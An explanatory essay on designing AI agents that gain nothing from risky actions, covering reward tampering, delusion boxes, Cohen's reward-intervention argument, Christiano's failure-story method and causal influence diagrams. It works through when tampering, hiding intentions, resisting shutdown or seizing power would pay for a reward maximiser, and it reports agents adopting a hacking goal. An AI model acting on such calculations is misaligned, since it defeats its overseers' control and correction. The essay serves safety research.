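# Designing AI agents to have no incentive for risky actions, and the modelling assumptions this requires

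## Agents, world-models and incentives

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve an objective. For some objectives, the most effective actions endanger people. The agent might seize control of the number that measures its success, resist shutdown, or manipulate its supervisors. Many safety measures try to block such actions or catch them in time. Another approach is to design the agent so that it would gain nothing from them, even if it knew how to carry them out. Researchers taking this approach have defined incentives formally, proposed designs, and proved theorems about some of these designs. The results depend heavily on what each design assumes about how the agent predicts the world.

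### An assistant and its score

In one example, an operator types a question, an AI assistant prints an answer on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a score between 0 and 1. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a similar setup for BoMAI, a theoretical agent that counts only the rewards of its current episode.

Each printed answer is an action. The operator's typed text is an observation, and the score is the reward, the number the agent receives as a measure of success. The history is all the actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that maps this history to the next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) instead defines a policy as mapping the history to a probability for each possible action. An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction whose rewards are added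 together. If one sitting of ten questions is an episode, its total reward lies between 0 and 10. The aim of reinforcement learning, the standard framework for such agents, is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

The score is a proxy for what the operator cares about, which is good answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats this as normal, because the designer's true preferences are too complex to codify and the agent must optimise a proxy instead. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task as the designer means it, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. If an operator overlooks a mistake and types 1, the two rewards differ even though the assistant did nothing to interfere with the score.

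### World-models and how an agent weighs them

To choose between two answers by their expected reward, the assistant needs some way of predicting what each would lead to. That is its world-model. In the definition of Cohen and colleagues, a world-model takes the history and a proposed action and returns a probability for every possible next observation and reward. (The term is a loose one. Zhu lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict actions along with observations among the things that go by the name. Only the predictive sense matters here.)

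Plenty of agents have no component that their builders would label a world-model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that, for a wide class of agents, the missing label makes little difference. They considered an agent that can pursue goals with up to n sub-goals in sequence, and that succeeds with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best achievable probability. From such an agent's choices alone, an observer can work out the probability P that a given action leads from one state of the environment to another, with an error of at most

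√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 with 51 sub-goals and at most 0.05 with 201. So an agent that handles long tasks well must have a fairly accurate model of its surroundings in its policy.

The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full, fixed dynamics and an agent that does not randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the conditions on observation and randomness, though the model an observer can extract from a randomised agent is less accurate. Under the original result, an agent may still do well without a good estimate of outcomes that its actions seldom produce. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach in its next step, an observer can infer nothing about the transition probabilities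 from its policy.

An agent that starts out ignorant has no single model to rely on. A Bayesian agent keeps many models and weights each by how probable it thinks that model is. The weights before it sees the evidence are the prior, and the weights afterwards are the posterior. To calculate a model's posterior weight, the agent multiplies the model's prior weight by the probability of the evidence under that model, then divides by the average of that probability over all the models, weighted by the prior.

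Suppose the assistant considers two models of how its operator scores answers, where every score is 0 or 1. Under the correctness model, a correct answer earns a 1 with probability 0.9 and a wrong answer with probability 0.1, whatever their length. Under the length model, a long answer earns a 1 with probability 0.8 and a short one with probability 0.2, whatever their accuracy. The assistant's prior is 0.4 on the correctness model and 0.6 on the length model. It has two candidate answers, one short and correct, the other long and wrong. The long, wrong answer has a slightly higher expected reward, at 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, compared with 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 for the short, correct one.

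Suppose the assistant tries the short answer anyway, since learning agents sometimes have to explore, and the operator types 1. The correctness model gave that score a probability of 0.9 and the length model gave it 0.2, for a weighted average of 0.48. The posterior weights are therefore 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.48 = 0.75 for correctness and 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.48 = 0.25 for length. In the next similar choice, the assistant expects 0.725 from the short correct answer and 0.275 from the long wrong one, so a single score has reversed its preference.

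This calculation averages over both models. BoMAI plans with only the most probable one, which here would be the correctness model.

Under this rule, a model with a prior weight of zero always stays at zero, so a Bayesian agent can arrive at the true model only if it gave that model a prior weight above zero. The rule also compares models only on what has happened. If two models gave the same probability to every score so far, the ratio of their weights has not changed, even if they disagree completely about an action the assistant has never tried.

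### Why a reward maximiser might seek power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a convergent instrumental goal as something that would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) starts from this definition. Self-preservation is the obvious candidate. Others are resources, information and open options, and most of these candidates can be classed as forms of power.

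The idea goes back largely to Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". His example, which he also used in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome under its objective, and it will act to prevent being switched off. It will also try to get more computing hardware, because that would improve its chess, and its objective doesn't account for the harm to the hardware's owners.

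Philosophers have since questioned whether agents will pursue power just because it would be useful to them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that predicting catastrophe requires showing that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems in the literature show this. He adds that language models understand human goals too well to misread them crudely, and reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rejected a hypothetical plan to give everyone tumours in order to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about an imaginary case may not match what it does when the reward is real. Tarsney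 is more sympathetic and proves versions of the convergence claim, but he also shows that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad's bank example works because he has other values to set against the money. An agent that maximises reward and nothing else has no such counterweight, and for that agent there is a more direct argument. In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before they reach it. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and r the average reward it expects without using one. Setting the box to output a reward of 1 for ever is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth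 at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, a bound that generously grants the agent perfect reward in every world without a box. Using the box is the better choice at the latest when

p > 1 / (2 − r).

The threshold for p is about 0.83 when r = 0.8 and about 0.67 when r = 0.5. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, but anyone can check this inequality by hand. The substantive assumption is that the agent has explored enough for p to exceed the threshold.

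Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code as well. In a simplified case, the optimal reward maximiser behaved exactly like an agent whose sole aim was to keep its own code intact, because it already received the maximum reward and could lose it only if its code changed. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, the one that sought knowledge about its environment had no consistent reason to use the box, because false inputs taught it nothing. The incentive to use the box therefore depends on the agent's objective and does not follow from intelligence alone.

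Everitt and colleagues call what happens with the box reward tampering, meaning that the agent raises its recorded reward by interfering with the process that produces it. The agent might alter the program that computes the reward, corrupt the information that program receives, or influence the feedback it learns from. They distinguish this from gaming a reward function, where the process runs as built but rewards the wrong behavior. For example, an assistant is gaming the reward function if it pads its answers because the operator likes long ones, but it is tampering if it fills the file where the computer stores its scores with 1s.

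To see what the second assistant could gain, suppose it counts all the reward it will receive over the next 1,000 questions, and that honest work earns an average of 0.8 per question.

| Course of action | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Answer the questions | 800 |
| Alter the stored scores; the operator notices after 50 questions and switches the assistant off | 50 |
| Alter the stored scores and keep the operator from intervening | 1,000 |

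Tampering is worse for the agent than honest work unless it can also hold on to the result, and that takes power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that an agent that expects to tamper has reason to prevent its own shutdown and, until it is strong enough to do so, to hide its intentions. If q is the assistant's estimate of its chance of keeping the operator out, tampering beats honest work when 1,000q + 50(1 − q) exceeds 800, which means q is above roughly 0.79. The threshold is lower when the agent does worse at honest work, falling to about 0.26 on a harder task with an honest average of 0.3.

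That calculation treats the takeover as a bet, and "risky" can mean either that an action endangers people or that its payoff is uncertain. Actions are often risky in only one of these senses. A takeover that is certain to succeed endangers people but is not a gamble, while an assistant that guesses at a crossword clue is gambling but harms nobody. Some designs work by changing an agent's attitude to gambles, but "risky" below means dangerous to people unless the text says otherwise.

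### Four reasons for not acting

Suppose an assistant has never changed its stored scores. There are four possible explanations, and inspecting the file alone can't distinguish between them. The assistant may be unable to change the scores, because no text it can print affects the file. It may not know how, because printing a certain string would trigger a bug that overwrites the scores, but no world-model it gives any weight to includes that bug. Something may stop it, such as a filter that discards the string after the assistant prints it. Or it may have nothing to gain, because altered scores would add nothing to the total it maximises.

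Some of these explanations hold up much better than others as agents improve. Inability was the usual explanation when Everitt and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. They expected the problem to become more common as capability grew. Ignorance is no more durable, because Richens and colleagues proved that an agent cannot get better at long tasks without a more accurate model of its environment. Filters and locks don't remove the agent's reason for acting. Omohundro warned that if a barrier stands between an intelligent system and its goals, the system will treat the barrier as one of its "problems to solve".

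An agent that gains nothing from a risky action has no incentive to take it. An agent has an incentive to influence some part of the world if doing so would further its own objective. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this notion. Everitt and colleagues look for designs that withstand arbitrary increases in capability, and Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would keep doing its task "even if it became omniscient".

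However, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent acts on the gain its world-model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts a gain from tampering, the agent still has a reason to try, and the attempt may do harm even though the reward never arrives.

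## The case for designing against the worst case

An agent may not take a dangerous action only because it lacks the ability or knowledge, or because something outside it blocks the action. These obstacles all weaken as the agent improves, and designers can't tell in advance how long they will last. A dangerous action that would serve the agent's objective therefore remains a risk even while an obstacle prevents it. If no dangerous action would serve the objective, learning more gives the agent no reason to take one.

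Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter imagined an omniscient BoMAI, and the same assumption can be used to test any such design. The test assumes that the assistant knows what printing any string would do, including the string that triggers the bug and overwrites the scores. If printing that string would raise the assistant's total, the design was relying on the assistant not knowing about it.

An agent that would have no incentive for risky actions if it had full knowledge may still take one if its knowledge is incomplete and it wrongly predicts a gain. A designer who plans for the worst case therefore has to allow for both full knowledge and any mistaken beliefs the agent could plausibly acquire.

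The argument also requires that no gain remains by any route, and it is easy to remove one and leave the rest. Michael Cohen, the lead author of the BoMAI papers, gives an example in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), where "X-risk" means existential risk. Designers could build an agent whose every prediction assumes that nobody will press its off switch. By its own predictions such an agent gains nothing from guarding the switch. But it may still gain from quietly starting a second program that secures its reward, and pressing the switch would not stop that program. Cohen is equally doubtful about having a person approve each action. Approval leaves the gain from seizing power where it was, and an agent advanced enough to seize power would already have to choose actions that look harmless. (For a weaker agent, a human check might well catch the attempt.)

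A safety measure can even add an incentive for risky actions. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for keeping a safe state, such as its starting state, within reach. Cohen objects that controlling the world is a very good way to do this.

### Searching for a story of failure

*My research methodology* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a general way to look for such gaps. It applies to any alignment proposal, not only those that remove incentives. Christiano wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described a broader goal, intent alignment, which requires an AI to be trying to do what its operators want.

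He proposes an algorithm and then looks for a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. If he finds one, he revises the algorithm and looks again. He also rejects an algorithm if a story shows that it could not compete with unsafe alternatives. He stops when he has a precise algorithm and can't find a story against it. He would then build it and see how it works in practice.

Christiano's first example is a tampering problem. An AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan with the best rating. In the failure story, the AI's predictive model captures ways of gaining influence that no rater can see, and some plans use them to gain enough influence to make the cameras show a fiction. Since the fiction can look better than any real outcome, the AI picks a plan that produces it. Christiano thought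 this was likely eventually, though far from certain, and his purposes required only that it be possible.

One proposed fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. Christiano objects that the AI may find its model through a search too complex for any assistant to retrace. The raters then cannot find out what the AI predicts about events off camera, such as what code a computer is running. A developer who refuses to use the model falls behind competitors who use it.

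Another possible fix is to search only for models that people can understand. Christiano tested this idea by imagining an AI that models the world atom by atom and learns a shortcut for reading its training data off the simulation, without ever learning how atoms relate to anything people care about. This story turned out to contradict itself, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. A milder version, in which the model is coarser than atoms but still alien to people, avoided this problem, so he went back to revising the algorithm.

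Christiano treats a story about how an AI causes harm as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He rejects it if filling in the details shows that it contradicts itself or something known about the world, or if it depends on the AI being too weak to understand roughly what people want. Its probability doesn't matter. If the only way to dismiss a story is to assume something about reality, he wants that assumption stated openly. The story must also explain what the AI learned, why training would favour it, and how it leads to harm. Saying that the designers overlooked something and disaster followed isn't enough.

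This still leaves a lot to judgement, and two careful people could disagree about whether a design has passed. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how to tell when a story is compelling enough to send the designer back to work, and Christiano replied that his bar was low.

The method quickly rules out relying on the assistant's ignorance of the bug, because the assistant could stumble on the string while exploring. The assumption that the assistant counts only the current episode's rewards is harder to attack. It fails only if the assistant can benefit before the episode ends, or if its world-model wrongly ties the current rewards to events outside the episode.

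### How much a general agent must know

There is a limit to how far a designer can prevent these scenarios by keeping dangerous knowledge from the agent. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent good at long tasks must have a fairly accurate model of its surroundings in its policy. Their proof shows which knowledge the theorem covers.

Suppose an observer wants to know how often action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The observer gives the agent the goal of returning to s and taking action a 100 times, after committing in advance to either "at most r of these tries will lead to s′" or "more than r will". The agent succeeds if its prediction is true. The observer repeats this with different values of r. If the true probability is 0.3, a perfect agent chooses "more than r" up to r = 29 and "at most r" from r = 30 onwards, because 30 is the median number of tries that lead to s′.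 The observer can therefore estimate the probability from the value of r at which the agent switches. The estimate is rougher for an agent that sometimes fails, because it switches less sharply.

Let a be the act of printing the string and s′ the state in which the scores have changed. If the string always works, the theorem's error bound is zero, however rarely the agent prints it, so long as the agent is competent at goals that involve printing it. An unreliable exploit is easier to miss. If the string works one time in a thousand, an agent that is perfect at 101 sub-goals may misestimate that probability by up to 0.0045, over four times its true value. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of the true value would take about 200,000 sub-goals.

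So a designer can't have an agent that is good at every long task in an environment but doesn't know about some reliable way to act in it. The result may not apply to an agent that is good at only some tasks, because the proof requires competence at a fairly small family of goals that involve the action in question. If the assistant were excellent at answering questions but hopeless at goals about scores files, the theorem would not imply that it knew about the bug.

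The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent shutdown and irreversible takeovers. An observer can extract a model from a policy even if the agent doesn't use that model to plan. Richens and colleagues make no claim about how the agent uses the model or what it knows in any deeper sense.

The experiments used agents trained on random behavior in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on competence. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, though a 20-state environment is much simpler than an office with people in it.

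By a related theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that performs well under a wide range of changes to its environment must have a policy that encodes a causal model of whatever affects its score (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). If an operator scores the agent, this model would cover much of the scoring process. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's decisions do not alter the variables that affect its score, and tampering violates this assumption.

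These results could also help overseers. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from a capable agent and using it to check the agent's plans. In principle, an overseer could then find out whether the agent's policy already encodes an exploit, but their algorithm would need to scale well beyond small environments.

### When an agent may treat the reward as its goal

An agent can know how to tamper without having a reason to do it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find a reason if it plans over the long term in an unfamiliar environment and has to learn its goal from feedback.

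One illustration is a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could hypothesise that its reward tracks the number on the box, or that it tracks the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward goes up, which only the camera hypothesis predicts.

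Designers can't fix this by sending better rewards. Every reward the agent receives is also an instance of someone sending a reward, so no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is to have rewards sent. Once the agent has settled on controlling what the camera sees, it has a reason to protect the camera. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (2022) lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that might damage the camera. The agent could always spend more energy on reducing those risks, which would put it in competition with people for energy.

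The conclusion depends on six assumptions. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid them. His own essay goes through each assumption and names designs that might violate them.

| Assumption | What would break it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | A less capable agent | It could not do the most demanding work |
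| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | A pessimistic agent, which plans around the worst outcome it finds plausible; a quantilizer, which samples from the better actions a person might take | Quantilizers may have a low ceiling on capability |
| It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the reward signal is the goal | Confinement to a toy world, such as a chessboard | Most economic work involves the real world |
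| It can test that hypothesis cheaply | A myopic agent, or one that stops learning | Many developers want long plans and continual learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an intervention, some available action probably achieves it | BoMAI's sealed room | The room is troublesome to set up |
| It can beat people in a contest that it is possible to win | Only a weaker agent | It could not do the most demanding work |

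The argument does not apply to an agent that only imitates people, because such an agent does not plan towards a learned goal. It also does not apply to an agent whose designers supply a complete and correct world-model, though Cohen thinks nobody could write one for the real world.

The assumption about cheap tests lends itself to a calculation. Suppose the assistant averages 0.8 per question and has N questions left to count. It gives probability p to the hypothesis that its reward comes from the scores file, and otherwise expects the reward to follow what the operator types. It can test this by printing the string, which uses up one question. If the file hypothesis is right, the assistant gets 1 on that question and on every later one. If it is wrong, the assistant gets 0 for that question and returns to honest work. Leaving aside the chance that the operator notices, the test is worth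 making when

pN + (1 − p) × 0.8(N − 1) > 0.8N, which simplifies to p > 4/(N + 4).

With 1,000 questions left, the threshold is about 0.004. Ring and Orseau's inequality gave 0.83 for the same average reward, but it compared using a delusion box forever with never using it, and a brief test gives up much less reward. With ten questions left, the threshold rises to about 0.29. A short horizon therefore discourages the test but doesn't rule it out. An assistant that gave the file hypothesis a probability of 0.5 would still try the string, so a myopic design needs another safeguard, such as the physical barrier in BoMAI.

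Cohen doubts that developers will break these assumptions by accident. He considers a future in which at least ten groups run very advanced long-term agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. Using estimates he calls deliberately optimistic, he gives a 10% chance that every such agent would still break at least one assumption. That figure is his personal judgement, from an essay written for a prize competition. The essay's title mentions peer review, but that review covered the 2022 paper, not his probabilities.

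### Usefulness, feasibility and realism

Worst-case demands could easily push designers towards useless systems, because an agent that does nothing has no dangerous incentives. Christiano guards against this by rejecting uncompetitive algorithms as well as unsafe ones. He expects experiments to help show how much extra computation safe methods need, which matters because needing 1.01 times the computation of an unsafe method is very different from needing 101 times as much. The drawbacks that Cohen lists are harder to dismiss, because people would want an advanced agent largely for its ability to plan ahead and learn on the job. These problems don't make ignorance or filters any more reliable, but they do make developers less likely to adopt the safer designs. Cohen looks partly to law to change that, although even his optimistic estimate gives governments only a 20% chance of preventing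 the dangerous kinds of agent.

There may also be no workable system that meets the standard. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that optimising hard for almost anything produces egregious misalignment by default, and that nobody can yet write code that avoids it. Christiano compared the problem to software security. Careless code might let a malicious zip file record a user's keystrokes, but careful programmers should be able to rule that out whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. The comparison is limited because software engineers have experience of blocking such attacks, while nobody has yet built a highly capable agent that meets Christiano's standard. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50% and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. If the search fails, he expects to find either simple hard cases that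 explain why or an extra assumption about the world that would make success possible.

Real training may also be more benign than the worst case. Christiano concedes that neural networks won't learn anything as tidy as the models in his stories. But he argues that powerful systems will probably still take steps that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating, and that he would not trust a technique on complicated reasoning if it failed on simple reasoning. This argument seems reasonable for choosing research problems, but it is a weaker reason to reject a method that works on the systems people actually build.

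The sharpest disagreement is over whether trained agents pursue reward at all. Levine notes, citing Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that an agent trained by reinforcement learning often does not adopt the reward as its own objective, especially when it later operates somewhere unlike its training environment. Cohen replies with the case of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each of them 50 times. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each new game and act on it. Cohen infers that an agent this capable would try the same strategy elsewhere and discover that it works there too. The example is convincing about what such an agent must be able to do, but the inference to other settings is less secure, since training could produce an agent that looks for the source of reward only in games.

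If Levine and Turner are right, the 2022 argument applies to fewer real systems, but designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward also protect against less. An agent that has picked up some other objective may still have reasons to seek power. Levine mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after another AI agent gave it to them. A designer who had examined only the objective set in training could have missed that goal. Cohen accepts a related limit, that an agent with no incentive to gain power might seek it anyway because its planning is imperfect. He expects such failures to become rarer as agents improve, but thinks it would be hard to be more than about 97% confident that they won't happen.

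## How an incentive is defined and found in a causal diagram

A designer has to find every gain from dangerous actions before removing them, and one tool for this is the causal influence diagram. It has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its objective, and nodes for the parts of the world that connect them. An arrow into the decision shows something the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow shows a direct causal effect.

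Decision analysts used an older kind of influence diagram to help people make better choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues used the causal version to predict what a machine learning system will do if it is good at maximising its objective. In one example, a recommender picks posts for a social media user and is rewarded for clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that match the user's interests, but not to polarise the user to get more clicks.

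### Adding numbers to a diagram

A diagram shows what affects what, but not by how much. To calculate anything, one needs a structural causal influence model (SCIM), which adds a hidden random factor to every node and a function to every node except the decision. The function calculates the node's value from its hidden factor and the nodes with arrows into it. The model also gives a probability for each value of the hidden factors, which are independent of one another. Because these factors are the only source of randomness, one can hold them fixed and ask what would have happened to the same user under a different decision.

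Suppose the recommender chooses between a neutral feed and a heated one. That choice is the decision node. The utility node, which holds the quantity the agent maximises, is the number of clicks per 100 posts. Between them is a chance node, the user's opinion, which is either moderate or partisan. Every user starts out moderate, and the hidden factor behind the opinion is whether the user is persuadable, which has a probability of 0.6. A persuadable user who gets the heated feed becomes partisan, and everyone else stays moderate. Clicks depend on both the feed and the opinion, with these made-up values:

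| Feed | Clicks from a moderate user | Clicks from a partisan user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30 | 20 |
| Heated | 25 | 50 |

The diagram therefore has three arrows: from feed to opinion, from opinion to clicks, and from feed directly to clicks.

The agent supplies the decision node's function, called a policy, which can use only what the agent observes. An optimal policy has the highest expected total utility. This recommender observes nothing about its users, so its policy is a choice of feed. The neutral feed gets 30 clicks and the heated feed gets 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 50 = 40 on average, so the optimal policy is to show the heated feed.

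The formal results cover models with a single decision, but choosing a policy for a long interaction can count as one decision. *MONA* (2025) instead applies the results to one action at a time, and shows that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive at each step to control every later state and reward. When a model has several decisions, the best rule for one may depend on the rule for another. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), which builds on SCIMs, uses a graphical test to rule out this dependence.

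### The gain from shifting opinions

The heated feed gets ten more clicks than the neutral one, but this difference combines the posts' direct effect with their effect through the user's opinion. The two effects can be separated by holding the user's opinion at what it would be under the neutral feed. Every user would then be moderate, and the heated feed would get 25 clicks. Shifting opinions therefore gains the recommender 40 − 25 = 15 clicks. Without that gain, the heated feed would get five fewer clicks than the neutral one.

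Everitt and colleagues base their definition of an instrumental control incentive on this comparison. Let U be the agent's total utility, X the variable in question and c what the agent observes. Write X(d) for the value that X would have had if the agent had made the decision d. Write U(X(d)) for the utility if X takes that value while everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

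E[ U(X(d)) | c ] ≠ E[ U | c ].

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) states more exactly which c and d count. For each optimal policy, there must be some c that can occur and some alternative decision d for which the two sides differ. In the example, X is the user's opinion and d is the neutral feed. The left side is 25 and the right side is 40, so the incentive exists.

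An instrumental control incentive doesn't always mean that the agent will change the variable, because the two sides only have to differ. Suppose that only 10% of users are persuadable. The heated feed then averages 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 50 = 27.5 clicks, and the recommender does better with the neutral feed, which averages 30. But if opinions shifted as they would under the heated feed, the neutral feed would average only 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. The recommender gains one click by leaving opinions alone, which also counts as an instrumental control incentive.

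Because the definition requires every optimal policy to pass the test, it can also miss dangerous behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes a recommender that knows whether its user prefers comedy or drama. It can match that taste, or it can show addictive content that anyone will watch. Both policies guarantee that the user watches, so both are optimal. If the diagram includes a variable for the craving that addictive content creates, only the manipulative policy depends on it, so by the definition there is no instrumental control incentive on the craving. An optimal recommender could still exploit it.

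### Finding incentives from the arrows

Designers rarely have numbers like these, but they can often draw the diagram. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one SCIM with that diagram has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram, such a path runs from the feed through the user's opinion to clicks.

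The theorem has two parts, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that if there is no such path, no SCIM with that diagram has the incentive, whatever its functions and probabilities. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X would have had the same value under any other decision, so replacing X with X(d) changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X cannot affect the utility. In both cases the two sides of the comparison are equal. This holds for every policy, optimal or not, so the absence of a path also rules out the hidden danger in the craving example.

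Completeness means that if the path exists, some SCIM with that diagram has the incentive. Carey and colleagues proved this by constructing a SCIM in which every variable is 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the node before it, and all other nodes are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1. Giving X the value it would have under a decision of 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

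So no test that uses only the diagram can do better. A test that flagged fewer variables would miss a real incentive in some model, and one that flagged more would include variables that no model gives the agent a reason to control. But a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If moderate and partisan users clicked equally often on each feed, the path would remain, but the agent would gain nothing by shifting opinions. Everitt and colleagues also note that the criterion cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The diagram is the same whether shifting opinions is worth 15 clicks or a hundredth of a click.

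### Removing an arrow

A designer can break the path by removing either of its arrows. Carey and colleagues see little hope of removing the arrow from feed to opinion, because what people read affects what they think. They suggest removing the arrow from opinion to reward. The company would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks.

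In the example, all users start out moderate, so the predicted clicks are 30 for the neutral feed and 25 for the heated one. The recommender now chooses the neutral feed. If the user's opinion were what the heated feed would have produced, the reward would still be 30, so the gain from shifting opinions has fallen from 15 clicks to zero. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still selects posts to suit the user. The change reduces the company's real clicks from 40 to 30.

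The prediction has to be about the original user. If the company trained the prediction model on people who had already spent a week reading heated posts, the model might predict 40 clicks for the heated feed. The recommender would then choose that feed again, although nothing in its diagram connects this user's opinion to its reward. Carey and colleagues suggest training on people who have each seen only one post. They also warn more generally that a missing incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

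Other designs leave the reward signal in place and have the agent ignore effects that pass through a chosen variable. Cohen and colleagues use the same kind of diagram to argue for BoMAI, where a physical barrier removes an arrow.

### Effects that bring no gain

An agent may change something it has no incentive to change. Suppose moderate users click 35 times on the heated feed instead of 25. The redesigned recommender now chooses the heated feed because it predicts 35 clicks, against 30 for the alternative, and 60% of users still become partisan. It would make the same choice if the feed changed nobody's opinion, so the change is a side effect and the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinion.

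Ward and colleagues make the same distinction in their formal definition of intention, which has the same graphical criterion. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would not set the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still set the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. A design that removes incentives therefore protects people from harm the agent would seek out, but preventing harm it causes as a side effect requires another safeguard.

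### Useful variables that the agent cannot reach

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, had used a broader notion. They asked whether the agent would do better if it could choose the rule that sets X, as well as its own policy. If g stands for that rule and π for the policy, X has a positive value of control when

max over π and g of E[U] > max over π of E[U].

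If the original recommender could set its users' opinions directly, it would make everyone partisan and get 50 clicks instead of 40, so opinion has a value of control of 10 clicks. The users' starting opinions have the same value of control, assuming people who arrive partisan stay partisan. But no feed can change what users thought before they arrived, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on their starting opinions.

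Carey and colleagues objected that the 2019 definition overstates what shapes an agent's behavior. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if the program can't cause this. The newer definition counts only what the agent can influence through its decision. The graphical criterion for value of control is correspondingly looser, requiring a path from X to the utility but not from the decision to X. It also ignores arrows that carry information an optimal agent doesn't need.

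Value of control is still worth checking in worst-case design, because a diagram may leave out a way for the agent to influence a variable. Everitt and colleagues mention in the 2019 paper that a particular sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes the game run arbitrary code. In principle, an agent could use this to rewrite its own reward. A diagram based on the game's rules would have no arrow from the agent's moves to the reward program, but it would show that controlling that program is valuable.

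The redesigned recommender has a similar weakness. Its reward depends on the company's record of each user's original opinion, and a user recorded as partisan would yield 50 predicted clicks on the heated feed. If the company starts updating that record from recent clicks, the feed can affect the record and the incentive returns. Checking value of control has the drawback of producing a long list that includes things no agent could plausibly change.

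The 2019 paper also analyses a scheme for getting useful forecasts from an assistant without giving it an incentive to influence events. An assistant rewarded for accuracy can have such an incentive because its answers may affect what happens. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, for example, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed tossing a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later scores it against what happened. The assistant therefore gains nothing from the effects of an answer that people read. Events still have a value of control when accuracy is rewarded, but the unread answer cannot affect them.
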